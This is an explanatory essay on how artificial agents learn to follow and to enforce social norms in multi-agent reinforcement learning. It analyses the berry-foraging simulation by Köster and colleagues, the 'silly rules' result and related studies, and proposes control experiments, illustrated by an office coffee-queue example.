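# Learning to enforce norms on others and learning to follow rules in multi-agent systems

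## What does an agent have to learn to follow a rule, and what to enforce one?

Norms are a group's mostly unwritten rules about which behaviour is permitted and which is forbidden. Members maintain them by reacting when somebody breaks them. Norms cover serious matters such as violence and property, and small ones such as how loudly to talk on a train. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot, a character in a simulation, or a program built on a language model. Several agents that share an environment and affect one another form a multi-agent system.

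An agent that joins such a system can learn to comply with its norms, by keeping its own behaviour within them, and to enforce them, by acting against others who break them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) groups both skills with learning the norms themselves under the term "normative cognition". Learning one skill may or may not teach an agent much about the other, so developers of AI agents that work among people may need to train and test for both.

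The example here is an office with one good coffee machine. At busy times, people hold their places in line by leaving their mugs in a row on the counter while they go back to their desks. Nobody has written this rule down, and nobody tells a newcomer about it on her first day.

### Norms, sanctions and punishment

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) adopts a definition from research on animals, under which a shared pattern of behaviour is normative only if individuals stick to it because of how others react to conformity and non-conformity. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, the landscape explains the pattern and no norm is involved. In an office where people line up their mugs at the coffee machine, a norm may be involved if they wait their turn because of what colleagues would otherwise think or say. The paper also requires that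 similar groups in similar circumstances could have settled on a different pattern; another office, for example, may serve whoever is standing at the machine.

*A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) gives an older, influential and more demanding definition. It defines a norm as a rule about what is required, permissible or forbidden that holds independently of any law or institution. People want to comply with it for its own sake, and violations typically arouse anger and blame, which sometimes lead to punishment. This may well be true of people, but the definition includes the motive to comply and comes close to including the motive to punish. That makes it awkward for testing whether a program has acquired either motive, a question the behavioural definition leaves open.

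A sanction is any cost or sign of disapproval that one agent imposes on another for a violation. Sanctions include a look, a correction, gossip, exclusion from the group and, at the extreme, physical force. In second-party punishment, the victim of the violation imposes the sanction. For example, the newcomer helps herself to coffee, and the man whose mug was first in the row complains. In third-party punishment, the sanction comes from someone the violation did not harm, such as a tea drinker with no mug in the row who tells her there is a queue.

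Researchers have mostly asked how groups get their members to comply. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute builds on a model by Hadfield and Weingast that deals instead with how ordinary members come to punish, and to punish the same things. The argument is that compliance follows once they do, because people avoid what gets them punished. This seems right for agents who can already foresee punishment, but someone still learning the norms may notice that a colleague is cold to her and have no idea why. Even in a group that enforces its norms perfectly, she has to learn to comply, and for that she needs what the essay calls normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future conduct.

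### Learning by trial and error

Much of the computational work on norms uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties. Sontuoso (2024), in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, describes the version with several agents. At each time step, every agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and every agent receives its own reward. An agent's policy is its way of choosing actions given what it observes. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward over time.

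Agents usually give later rewards less weight. An agent that expects rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on tries to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a penalty a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same penalty now.

Delay makes learning harder still, because the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions brought on the penalty, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the newcomer passes the mugs at ten o'clock and a colleague is curt with her at lunch. In between, she also borrowed a chair, took a loud phone call and left a window open. Any of these might be the reason. If the colleague had spoken up at the machine, the newcomer would have had little to work out. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) study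 simulated agents that forage for berries, one kind of which is poisonous after a delay. They make the same point about punishment in general, that swift and certain punishment makes trial-and-error learning easier.

Having several learners in one environment complicates learning further, because each agent is part of the world the others are learning about. An action that works today may not work next month. An agent that becomes good at punishing an act gives the others a reason to avoid it, while a lack of punishment can have the opposite effect. In the office, if everyone is too busy in December to object to queue-jumping, a newcomer who starts that month learns that queue-jumping works.

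### Learning what the norm is

To follow or enforce a norm, an agent must first learn what the norm forbids or requires. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm as a function *v* that takes the history of an agent's situations and actions and returns 0 if the history complies and 1 if it contains a violation. An agent knows the coffee norm if it can classify histories this way. Drawing coffee ahead of three waiting mugs gets a 1, and filling the kettle beside them gets a 0. The function can take anyone's history, the newcomer's or a colleague's, and it doesn't specify how anyone will respond to the result.

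Computer scientists have long treated discovering what a rule requires as a task in itself. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) describes "open" communities of software agents, in which nobody gives a visiting agent the norms and it has to detect them. A newcomer can learn a norm by being told it, by being sanctioned, by seeing someone else sanctioned, or by watching people pass up things they evidently want. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan build on the last of these. For example, if a colleague comes in for coffee, finds the machine idle, but puts his mug behind two others and leaves, his behaviour suggests that there is a rule.

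Such inferences are sometimes wrong. The simulated learners of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also came to believe in prohibitions that nobody held, because the others happened never to do certain things. Likewise, if nobody uses the machine after six because everyone has gone home, the newcomer might conclude that it is off limits then.

Knowing the content does not by itself make anyone comply. For a single norm, the reward that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give their agents comes down to

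R′ = R − P · C · *v*

where R is the ordinary reward of an act, P is the probability the agent assigns to the norm's being in force, C is the cost the agent attaches to breaking it, and *v* is 1 if the act would be a violation. Say that coffee right now is worth 2 to the newcomer and C is 5. While she is only 30 per cent sure of the rule, the expected cost is 1.5 and she goes ahead. At 60 per cent it is 3, and she waits. Learning about content changes P, whereas C is a matter of motive, and two people with the same P can behave quite differently. A sanction works on both sides at once, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out: it is evidence that the norm exists and a reason to keep it.

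### The steps of complying and of enforcing

Each skill breaks down into steps, and only some of them call on the content of the norm in question.

| Skill | Step | In the office | Does the step need this norm's content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | See that the rule applies | There are mugs on the counter | Yes |
| Compliance | Foresee that one's own act would break it | Pressing the button now would mean passing three mugs | Yes |
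| Compliance | Choose to forgo the act | Coffee now, or no trouble later | No, only a sense of what a violation costs |
| Compliance | Find and carry out another act | She adds her mug to the row and comes back in time | Partly, to know which acts are allowed |
| Enforcement | Notice what another agent did | A colleague is filling a cup | Hardly, though it helps to know where to look |
| Enforcement | Classify it as a violation | His mug was not first | Yes, unless somebody else has done the classifying |
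| Enforcement | Decide whether and how to respond | A remark, a look or nothing | No, but other norms bear on it |
| Enforcement | Carry out the response | She catches his eye and nods at the mugs | No |

To comply with a rule, the newcomer has to recognise in advance that something she might do would be a violation. She need not do this consciously. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, gives the example of Victorian children who stood up whenever an adult entered the room. They may first have learned to do this from rewards and punishments, but with repetition it became a reflex. However, such a reflex applies to only one norm, so learning to stand up for adults would not help the newcomer follow a rule about coffee.

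Finding a permitted alternative can be hard. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan remark that producing behaviour that complies with a norm is generally harder than recognising it, and one of their simulations supports this. Some agents, the farmers, were certain that they had a duty to pay a cleaner in apples and were motivated to do so, but they had to run after him to pay him. After 300 time steps, an observer watching them was on average only 40 per cent confident that the duty existed, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of fulfilling it.

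An enforcer judges an act that someone else has already committed. This often takes the same classification as following the rule, but an enforcer can sometimes rely on another cue. In the berry simulation, the software changes the colour in which other agents see a violator, so an enforcer only has to learn that agents of that colour are worth punishing. Results from this set-up are therefore evidence about how agents learn to notice violators, decide whether to punish them and carry out the punishment, but they provide very little evidence about how agents learn to tell right acts from wrong ones. Similarly, if the newcomer joined in whenever three colleagues were already glaring at someone, she would not have to judge the act herself.

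Heyes suggests that enforcement can also come from a preference for the familiar. People and many other animals find the unexpected unpleasant, so a small child may be unfriendly to somebody who behaves oddly. This punishes unusual behaviour, even though the child has not classified anything as forbidden and does not intend to punish. If Heyes is right on this point, some enforcement does not require the enforcer to know any norm, but she offers her theory as a framework for testing and does not claim to have proved it.

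Norms also govern how to respond to a violation. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* uses the established term metanorms for these informal rules about enforcement, and notes that they vary a good deal between societies. They probably vary between offices too; the proper response to a queue-jumper might be a joke in one office and a quiet word afterwards in another. A newcomer can know the mug rule and still embarrass herself by shouting at a director who breaks it. She may also keep quiet because she alone would bear the awkwardness of speaking up, while everyone would benefit from the orderly queue. Economists call this second-order free-riding.

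### Four tests of separateness

Two skills can involve different steps and still pose a single learning problem, as addition and subtraction arguably do. Four kinds of evidence would suggest that compliance and enforcement are separate learning problems.

Learning to follow a rule and learning to enforce one draw on different information and different rewards. To follow a rule, an agent has to connect its own acts with what then happens to it, while to enforce one, it has to watch others' acts and learn what comes of responding to them, including thanks, resentment and lost time. The simulation by Köster and colleagues builds in this difference. Agents cannot see their own change of colour, so when they judge their own behaviour they lack the cue that guides them in punishing others. Outside simulations, the two kinds of information overlap. If somebody tells the newcomer the rule about the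 mugs, she can use that information both to follow the rule and to enforce it.

The order in which agents learn to follow and enforce rules is a second kind of evidence about whether these are separate skills. If agents always acquire one before the other, the two can hardly be a single ability that arrives all at once. Researchers disagree about which comes first. Köster and colleagues found that their agents learned to punish first and to comply afterwards, while Heyes holds that in children early enforcement builds on early compliance. A fixed order is fairly weak evidence on its own, because the later skill might be a harder version of the earlier one.

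Transfer, meaning improvement on one task from practice on another, gives a sharper test. Suppose the newcomer changes jobs, and her new colleagues have no rule about coffee but a strict one about booking meeting rooms. Her habit of putting down a mug is now useless, but her skill at objecting without giving offence may still help her. Köster and colleagues claim that much of what an enforcer does is directed at the violator rather than the violation, so it carries over to any norm, whereas compliance has to be learned norm by norm. Judging by the steps in the table, this claim looks strongest for carrying out a response and weakest for classification, which an enforcer in the new job would have to learn afresh.

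The fourth test is dissociation, in which one ability is present, or changes, without the other. Most workplaces have somebody who always waits his turn but never objects when others don't, and perhaps somebody who polices the row of mugs but slips past it when alone. Cases in both directions are stronger evidence of separate abilities than cases in only one, since a one-way pattern could just mean that enforcement is harder. The silent colleague may know how to object but think it not worth the trouble, in which case he differs from the others in motive and not in what he has learned. To distinguish a lack of motive from a lack of ability, an experimenter would have to make objecting worth his while and see whether he can do it.

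The two skills could pass these tests and still depend on the same knowledge of norms. Sripada and Stich propose a model in which a single mental database of norms feeds both the motive to comply and the motive to punish. If they are right, correcting the newcomer's idea of the rule would change both how she queues and whom she frowns at, while losing the urge to punish would not change how she queues.

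The other form of dependence is between agents. An agent can learn compliance from sanctions only if other agents enforce the rule. Similarly, serving and returning are separate skills in tennis, but a player can learn to return serves only if someone else serves. If none of her colleagues objects, the newcomer may go on passing the mugs for months, though one remark at the machine in her first week might have been enough to stop her.

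## Which is learned first when agents start from nothing?

A newcomer to an office has followed and enforced other norms all her life, so watching her would reveal little about how either skill begins. Simulated agents can start without that experience. The agents in Köster and colleagues' berry simulation began as neural networks with random weights and had no concept of a norm, a violation or a punishment. Groups of these agents learned to punish before they learned to comply. This seems sound as a description of the groups, but it leaves open whether an individual agent has to be able to enforce a norm before it can learn to follow it.

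### The berry world

The agents move around in a rectangle of 33 by 12 pixels, where each berry and each agent takes up one pixel. Each agent sees a square of 15 by 15 pixels around it, and can step, turn, or fire a "punishing beam" at a nearby agent. Its neural network takes in these pixels and outputs an action and a prediction of future reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights when the reward is better or worse than predicted.

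In many game-theory models of norms, punishing is a single choice with a known payoff. Here an agent has to learn to spot its target, get close to it and aim. In their plain-language account of the work, Köster and colleagues stress that enforcing and complying are both complex skills that need training.

A population has 12 agents. For each episode of 1,000 time steps, the software picks eight of them at random and puts them in the world together. Every agent has its own network and learns only from its own experience, so one agent's better aim can affect another's foraging only by changing what the other agent experiences, mainly how often it gets hit and for what.

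Berries come in 24 colours and regrow fast enough that agents hardly compete for them. Each is normally worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 time steps after an agent eats one, each berry it collects brings only 1 point. A poisoned agent that collects 20 berries at this lower value earns 60 points less than it otherwise would, so pink berries are worth avoiding even where no rule forbids them. This is hard to learn because, by the time the rewards shrink, the agent has eaten many other berries and perhaps met several other agents, and nothing it can see shows that the poison is the cause.

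The training method probably makes this harder, because the networks learn from stretches of 100 time steps and the stretch in which an agent eats a pink berry always ends before the poison acts. A network can connect the berry to the poison's effect only through its memory and its own predictions of later reward.

The researchers compared populations that had no rules with populations that had a taboo on eating pink berries, which they call the important rule. A third set had this taboo and another on a harmless berry. Under the taboo, an agent that eats a pink berry changes colour, which only other agents can see, and stays that way until another agent hits it with the beam. Köster and colleagues compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly label an act unlawful, but ordinary citizens had to deal with the offender.

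| Event | Agent that acts | Agent it hits | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry while healthy | +4 | | +4 |
| Eats a berry while poisoned | +1 | | +1 |
| Hits an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Hits a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The 15 points in the last row are the 35-point reward for hitting a marked agent minus the 20-point penalty for using the beam. Even a correct punishment leaves the group worse off at that moment, so it can benefit the group only by changing what agents do later.

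### When punishing and complying pay

The payoffs imply a break-even point for each skill. The simplified calculation below is not from Köster and colleagues, and it ignores time at first.

Suppose an agent has another agent in range and *p* is the probability that this target is marked. Hitting it brings, on average,

15p − 20(1 − p) = 35p − 20

points. This is positive when *p* is above 20/35, or about 57 per cent. An agent that cannot yet tell marked from unmarked agents will lose points by firing unless more than half of those around it are marked.

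For compliance, take a taboo berry that is harmless, so that only punishment counts against it. Let *q* be the amount by which eating it raises the agent's chance of getting hit. Eating it brings

4 − 35q

points, so leaving it alone pays when *q* is above 4/35, or about 11 per cent. If another berry lies just as near, the agent gives up almost nothing by complying, and an even smaller risk is enough. Delay works the other way. The agents discount later rewards by 1 per cent per time step, so if the hit comes 50 steps after the berry, the break-even point rises to about 19 per cent.

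*q* depends on how much eating a pink berry raises an agent's chance of being hit. At the start of training, agents fire at random, so an agent that has just eaten a pink berry is no more likely to be hit than any other. It may be hit often, but those hits carry no information about pink berries until other agents fire more readily at marked agents than at unmarked ones. From then on, even fairly poor enforcement is enough, since a one-in-five chance of punishment makes eating the berry a loss on average.

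Punishing, by contrast, has a high break-even point, but the agent gains 15 points or loses 20 as soon as it fires, while the target's colour is in plain view. This makes credit assignment about as easy as it gets in this world, and much easier than connecting a berry with a hit that may come dozens of steps later.

Early on, agents may reach the first break-even point without being good at telling marked agents from unmarked ones, because marks last until somebody removes them. If all 24 types of berry were equally common and nobody punished anybody, 57 per cent of agents would carry a mark after eating about 20 berries each, and firing at the nearest agent would roughly break even.

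An agent that chases a violator misses berries it could have eaten in that time. For a healthy agent, a correct hit is worth as much as 3.75 berries, so missing four results in a small loss. A poisoned agent gets only 1 point per berry, so it can miss up to 15 before the chase stops being worthwhile. Punishing should therefore be most attractive while most agents are still eating poison. Köster and colleagues mention the opportunity cost of punishing in general terms, but do not report whether poisoned agents punish more.

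### The order in which groups learned

Without a rule, agents did not learn to avoid the poison, and the share of time they spent poisoned did not fall during training. Under the taboo, that share soon dropped below the level in populations without rules. After the first phase of learning, groups with the taboo earned more total reward than groups without rules, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

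In every population, wrongful punishment fell first, as agents stopped hitting unmarked targets. This happened fastest where there were no rules, because hits never earned a reward there. Under the taboo, hits on marked agents then rose steeply, which the researchers interpreted as growing skill at enforcement. Later, these hits and the number of pink berries eaten declined together.

The time agents spent marked fell steadily throughout. This could have happened because agents broke the taboo less often, or because others hit them sooner afterwards, which removed the mark. If enforcers had only become quicker, the number of pink berries eaten would have stayed high. That number also fell, so the agents were complying with the taboo more often.

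Agents had fewer violators to punish late in training, so the decline in punishment does not show that they had become worse at enforcement or less inclined to punish. The number of punishments depends on opportunity as well as skill, and it would be zero in a group that complied perfectly.

This order largely follows from the simulation's design. Before reporting any results, Köster and colleagues reason that agents will have to learn to punish effectively before they can learn to avoid a taboo, because only punishment gives them a motive to avoid it. The agents cannot work out for themselves what is poisonous, nobody tells them the rule, and they have no urge to imitate one another. Only other agents' punishments can teach them to comply, so if a group learns to comply at all, some enforcement has to come first.

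Early shots are mostly unprofitable, so the agents might have given up the beam before they learned whom to aim it at. They didn't, but that result depends on a generous reward for correct hits. In an earlier draft, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) describe populations with the important rule that learned to punish accurately and then went back to hitting unmarked agents. They note that such instabilities are common when neural networks learn by reinforcement. Agents may therefore learn enforcement first and still need to relearn it later.

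### Early punishment and later compliance

If punishment teaches compliance, groups that punish more at the start should do better afterwards. Köster and colleagues tested this in the 15 populations that had the important rule. They compared each population's average punishment per episode in the first 200 million time steps, the first fifth of training, with its average time spent poisoned in the next 200 million. Populations with a lot of early punishment spent much less time poisoned later (correlation of −0.79).

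This relationship is strong, but the sample of 15 is small, and by a standard calculation the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.47 and −0.93. In the populations with the extra taboo, the correlation was only −0.39 and could easily be chance. However, these populations all punished a lot early on and all spent little time poisoned later, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

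The researchers acknowledge another weakness of group records. What an agent does depends on what the others are doing, so it is hard to tell from the record of an episode what any one agent has learned. An agent may eat few pink berries because it has learned to avoid them, or because it spends its time chasing another agent.

To get around this, the researchers borrowed a method from psychology laboratories and tested agents alone. They saved each agent's network at 20 evenly spaced points in training. They placed each saved agent in a small black room, empty except for one object in front of it, either a berry or a marked agent, and counted the time steps until it ate the berry or fired at the agent. Each test lasted at most 30 steps. They ran every test 20 times with learning switched off, so the agents could not learn from the tests.

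Agents from populations with the taboo learned to avoid the pink berry in the empty room, where nobody could punish them, while agents from populations without rules did not. The agents trained with the taboo had therefore learned more than to behave when an enforcer is in sight. They carried over a response that training had built in, whereas a person who follows a rule when alone may have reasons for doing so.

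The researchers repeated the correlation analysis using the test results. The more readily a population's agents fired at the marked agent early in training, the less readily they ate the pink berry later (correlation −0.86, again across 15 populations).

The −0.86, like the −0.79, applies to populations rather than individual agents. Groups of good early punishers became groups of good compliers, but the correlation doesn't show whether the same agents did both. The paper's results section describes it as a link between an agent's early punishing and the same agent's later eating. According to the methods section, however, the researchers averaged the scores over all 12 agents of a population before correlating them. They had a good statistical reason, since agents that learn together are not independent cases.

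The set of objects also lacked an unmarked agent, though it included several berries and a marked agent. An agent that fired at anybody would therefore have scored as highly on this test as one that fired only at violators. Since wrongful punishment fell early in the full simulation, indiscriminate firing probably explains only part of the early scores, but the single-object test cannot show how much.

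### Can the correlations carry the causal claim?

Köster and colleagues conclude that learning to comply builds on other agents having first learned to enforce. Comparing populations with and without the taboo supports part of this quite well. The researchers chose which populations had the taboo and kept the world otherwise the same, so the taboo and what came with it caused the agents to avoid the poison.

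However, the taboo also introduced a mark and a reward for hitting marked agents, which led to a great deal of well-aimed punishment. The researchers never varied the punishment on its own, so their argument about its effect relies on the two correlations, which have a rival explanation. Each population started from different random weights and had different early experiences, so some may have learned everything faster, including how to recognise objects and move towards them. Such a population would punish more in the first fifth of training and avoid pink berries sooner in the second, even if the punishment had no effect on the avoidance.

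Köster and colleagues present the empty-room tests as a solution to confounding. The tests remove the influence of nearby agents, but not the influence of having learned quickly, because both tests use the same networks with the same history.

Reverse causation is less of a worry. A population that ate many pink berries early would have had more marked agents to punish. If it had kept eating as many berries, it would also have spent more time poisoned later, and the correlation between early punishment and later poisoning would have been positive.

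The researchers could easily have tested whether punishment teaches compliance by disabling the beam in some of the populations for the first 200 million steps and then switching it on. If it does, those populations should have kept eating pink berries until the beam worked, and begun to avoid them some time after.

The designers also supplied two things that a real group has to produce for itself. The software set which berry was taboo and marked every violator without error. It also rewarded agents for correct punishment, whereas people often punish at a loss to themselves. Köster and colleagues write that they have not shown that punishment will evolve, only that agents can learn to punish when it earns them a reward. With a smaller reward, or none, agents might never have learned to punish, and then there would have been no enforcement to teach them to comply.

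The mark also makes enforcement easier to learn than compliance, because only agents learning to comply have to find out which of the 24 berries is forbidden. Without the mark, enforcers would have to find that out too. Enforcement would presumably still come first in this world, because agents have no other way to learn compliance, but it would no longer be easier to learn.

### Whose enforcement teaches whom?

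Other agents always deliver the punishment that teaches an agent to comply, so an agent that aims very badly, among 11 that aim well, should learn to avoid pink berries about as fast as the others.

The correlation across populations can therefore differ from the correlation within them. The best punisher in a population may even comply slightly less than the other agents, because it can't punish itself and so faces slightly weaker enforcement. The researchers tested each agent separately before averaging the results, so a first check would be to compare agents within the same population. If those that learned to punish earlier than the others also learned to comply earlier, that would be some evidence that the two are linked within individual agents.

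Such a link is plausible. An agent looking for marked targets may see a neighbour step onto a pink berry and change colour. The networks are trained to predict their next observations as well as to maximise reward, which encourages them to learn this pattern. A network that has learned to expect a colour change after a pink berry already distinguishes pink berries from others, and this might help it connect stepping onto one itself with the hits that follow. But it could also learn that connection from the hits alone.

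The order also depends on the kind of learner. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation, newcomers learn to comply without punishing anybody, and the researchers report that learning by observation takes orders of magnitude less experience than trial-and-error learning from sanctions. But these newcomers don't start from nothing, because they already have a model of how their world works and a set of possible rules to choose from. Children can also learn from sources other than punishment, so the opposite order that Heyes proposes for them does not conflict with the berry results.

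### The missing experiment

Testing whether an agent's own enforcement helps it to comply would require removing the delay while the other agents learn to punish. Researchers could train a population under the important rule, use the single-object tests to select agents that reliably punish marked targets, and freeze their weights. They could then place one new agent with random weights among seven of these trained enforcers, so that it would face effective punishment from its first step.

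Only half the newcomers would have a working beam. If both halves learned to avoid pink berries equally fast, an agent would not need to enforce the rule in order to follow it, and the order found by Köster and colleagues would come entirely from the time a group needs to produce its first competent enforcers. If the newcomers without a beam learned more slowly, something about punishing others would seem to help. The researchers would also have to add a few programmed violators, because the frozen enforcers would rarely eat pink berries. Without violators, the newcomers with a beam would have hardly anyone to practise punishing, and the two halves would barely differ.

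A second comparison would test for transfer more directly. Before joining the enforcers, some newcomers would practise hitting marked agents in a world without pink berries, where they could learn how to punish but not what the taboo forbids. Others would spend the same time chasing a neutral moving target for the same reward. Both groups would arrive with practice at seeing, moving and aiming, so if the first group then learned to avoid pink berries faster, those general skills could not explain the difference.

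Researchers could also run the experiment in reverse, giving a beam to agents that had learned to comply without ever having one and measuring how soon they hit the right targets, compared with agents that had only foraged. They would again need programmed violators. In one version the violators would carry the mark, and in another they would not, so the learner would have to judge the act itself. Knowing which berry is taboo should help little in the first version but might help a lot in the second.

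Much of the equipment for the missing experiment already exists. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of simulated worlds in which trained agents form a "background population". In visitor mode, these agents outnumber the agents under test, and one use of this mode is to see whether a visitor can pick up the residents' norms and act on them. But Melting Pot's rules reserve the background populations for testing, so no agent trains with them. The experiment would need the same arrangement, but with agents learning in it.

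The closest experiment so far is in *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks from scratch in a world where the software penalised every violation immediately and the learner could not punish anyone. On the layout used in training, two kinds of network finished their task without a violation in only 8.0 and 12.7 per cent of test episodes (33.3 and 44.4 per cent for norms about where an agent may go), and they often just waited. Each network trained for one million time steps, compared with hundreds of millions in the berry world, so short training may partly explain the low scores. Still, the results suggest that reliable punishment is not enough to make compliance quick to learn. The experiment did not test whether being able to punish others would have helped.

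## Does practice at enforcing one norm help with another?

Köster and colleagues built the berry world mainly to explain why human societies have so many rules that seem pointless. Their explanation depends on their view that skill at enforcing one norm transfers to others, while compliance has to be learned for each norm. If so, a group could get better at enforcing its useful rules by practising on useless ones. In the simulation, a useless rule did help, but enforcers saw the same mark whichever rule an agent had broken, so the result is weak evidence that skill at enforcing one norm carries over to another.

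*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Its example comes from ethnographers' work with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men make arrows 1.4 to 1.7 metres long, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although cold arrows would presumably work too. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. Such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. In the office with the coffee machine, a silly rule might be that the handles of the waiting mugs must face the wall.

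### A taboo on a harmless berry

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with two taboos, one on the poisonous pink berry and one on a harmless teal berry. They compared these with the 15 populations that had only the pink taboo. Eating either berry gave an agent the same mark, and hitting a marked agent earned 15 points whichever berry it had eaten.

The extra rule seems wasteful because every correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, and a berry is worth only 3 points more to a healthy agent than to a poisoned one. Punishing an agent for eating a teal berry therefore raises the group's total score only if it eventually leads to healthy agents, rather than poisoned ones, eating about seven more berries.

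Early in training, the groups with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and punished more than the groups with one taboo, but both behaviors then declined faster. The two-taboo groups ended up eating fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many types were forbidden, and they consistently spent less time poisoned.

The researchers divided training into ten time bins and compared the groups' total reward in each. Groups with the silly rule earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth bins. The reported statistics imply gaps of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations, which are large. But with ten comparisons, some gaps could arise by chance, and only those in the fourth and fifth bins remain significant after the researchers corrected for this. The advantage was also temporary, which fits the idea that the silly rule speeds up learning, because once agents punish well they need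 no more practice, but punishing teal-eaters still reduces the group's reward.

In the tests with a single object in an empty room, agents from the groups with two taboos fired at the marked agent more readily and avoided the pink berry more. Their enforcement also seems to have been more stable, since in the earlier draft by Köster and colleagues, only populations without the silly rule relapsed into hitting unmarked agents.

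It is less clear that the extra punishment caused these gains. Among the 15 populations with two taboos, those readier to fire at the marked agent early on tended to eat the pink berry less later in the single-object tests (a correlation of −0.46). Like the −0.39 from full episodes, this could be chance, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.79 to 0.07. If the correlation is weak, that could be because these populations varied little or because extra punishment stops helping beyond a certain amount.

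The draft also reports runs with 6 to 10 players, 16 to 28 types of berry, and delays of 50 to 150 time steps before the poison acts. The researchers expected the silly rule to help more in crowded worlds, where agents see more violations and are closer to violators, and in worlds where the poison is harder to identify. All three factors affected how much the silly rule helped, and the benefit tended to grow as expected, though not steadily. For example, it peaked at 8 players, the standard setting. The researchers had used results from that setting to choose which stage of training to compare, so the peak may partly reflect that choice.

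### One mark for every violation

In the groups with two taboos, an enforcer only had to learn to hit agents of the marked colour. The mark it saw, the response required and the points it earned were the same whether the target had eaten a pink or a teal berry. An agent could therefore learn to enforce both taboos well without learning that there were two. Köster and colleagues point out that punishment was identical for both rules and that this gave the networks an opportunity to generalise. But it also means that the designers built in much of the generality that the paper attributes to enforcement as a skill.

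Some real systems do use a common label. A guard with a list of banned customers can turn them away without knowing what each of them did. If the shop starts banning people for a new offence, the guard can enforce those bans from the first day. Köster and colleagues are probably right about systems like this.

Most everyday violations look different from one another, and an enforcer has to know what to look for. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses a world in which an agent's colour shows what it did last. Agents that plant red, green or blue berries take on that colour, and those that eat without planting tend to turn grey. The group, not the software, determines which colours attract punishment, and different groups settled on different berries.

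Vinitsky and colleagues compare these colours to the chocolate on the face of a child who has stolen a cookie. Someone who sees the chocolate can disapprove without having seen the theft, but only if they know the cookies were off limits. Similarly, an enforcer that moves from a group that plants red berries to one that plants blue berries might skilfully chase the agents that are following the new group's norm.

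In the berry world, suppose one agent in five has broken a new rule and an experienced enforcer can't tell which. Each hit then changes the enforcer's score by 35 × 0.2 − 20 = −13 points on average. Better aim increases the total loss because the enforcer hits more often. It would do better not to fire until it learns to recognise the new violation.

Agents can also forget what counts as a violation. In Vinitsky and colleagues' model, each agent has a classifier, a network that learns to predict which behaviour the group will punish. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's reward rose early and then fell. The researchers could not establish why, but one of their suggestions is that the classifiers forgot. Once a behaviour dies out, nobody punishes it, so the network gets no new examples. Practice on a silly rule would not obviously prevent this, because agents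 might keep the habit of enforcing rules but still forget which other behaviours they used to punish.

The case for transfer is much stronger for the skill of responding to a violation. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026, *Reading the Room*) note that people typically sanction with silence, avoidance, shows of disapproval or exclusion, which often don't reveal which rule somebody broke. A person who has learned to give a disapproving look can use it for almost any violation. Metanorms limit this, since the same look may be too mild for one offence and too harsh for another. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* investigates whether people extend a way of punishing to violations they have not seen before.

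An agent could also enforce different norms by looking up what is forbidden. *Altared Environments* describes a planting world with an "altar" in the middle that displays the approved berry colour. Agents gain 10 points for punishing anybody of another colour and lose 10 for punishing anybody of the approved colour. Agents with an altar earned more than agents under the same rule without one, and their correct punishments kept increasing during training. If they had learned to read the altar, they could enforce a new norm as soon as it appeared there. But the altar showed red in all the reported experiments, so the agents may have learned to punish whoever wasn't red. Changing the colour between episodes would show which they had learned.

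### More targets

The second taboo also gave enforcers more agents to hit, which could explain the benefit without any transfer between norms. If all types of berry are equally common and nobody punishes, firing at the nearest agent breaks even once agents have eaten about 10 berries each, instead of 20. Agents therefore have less reason to stop using the beam before they learn to aim it. They also get more practice at finding and hitting marked agents, as they would if the pink taboo alone had produced twice as many violations.

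The second taboo should make compliance harder to learn in one respect. An agent already marked for eating a teal berry presumably adds nothing to its risk by eating a pink one, and when another agent punishes it, either berry could be the reason. Agents still got better at avoiding the pink berry, which suggests that the gain from better enforcement outweighed this difficulty.

### Controls that would test the claim

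Researchers could first give each taboo its own mark, so that agents that eat pink berries turn violet and those that eat teal berries turn orange. Some harmless berries should also change an agent's colour, with the usual penalty for hitting an agent that has eaten them. Otherwise, enforcers could succeed by firing at anyone who looks unusual. If practice at enforcing the teal taboo still helped agents learn to punish violet targets, they must be reusing their ability to approach and aim.

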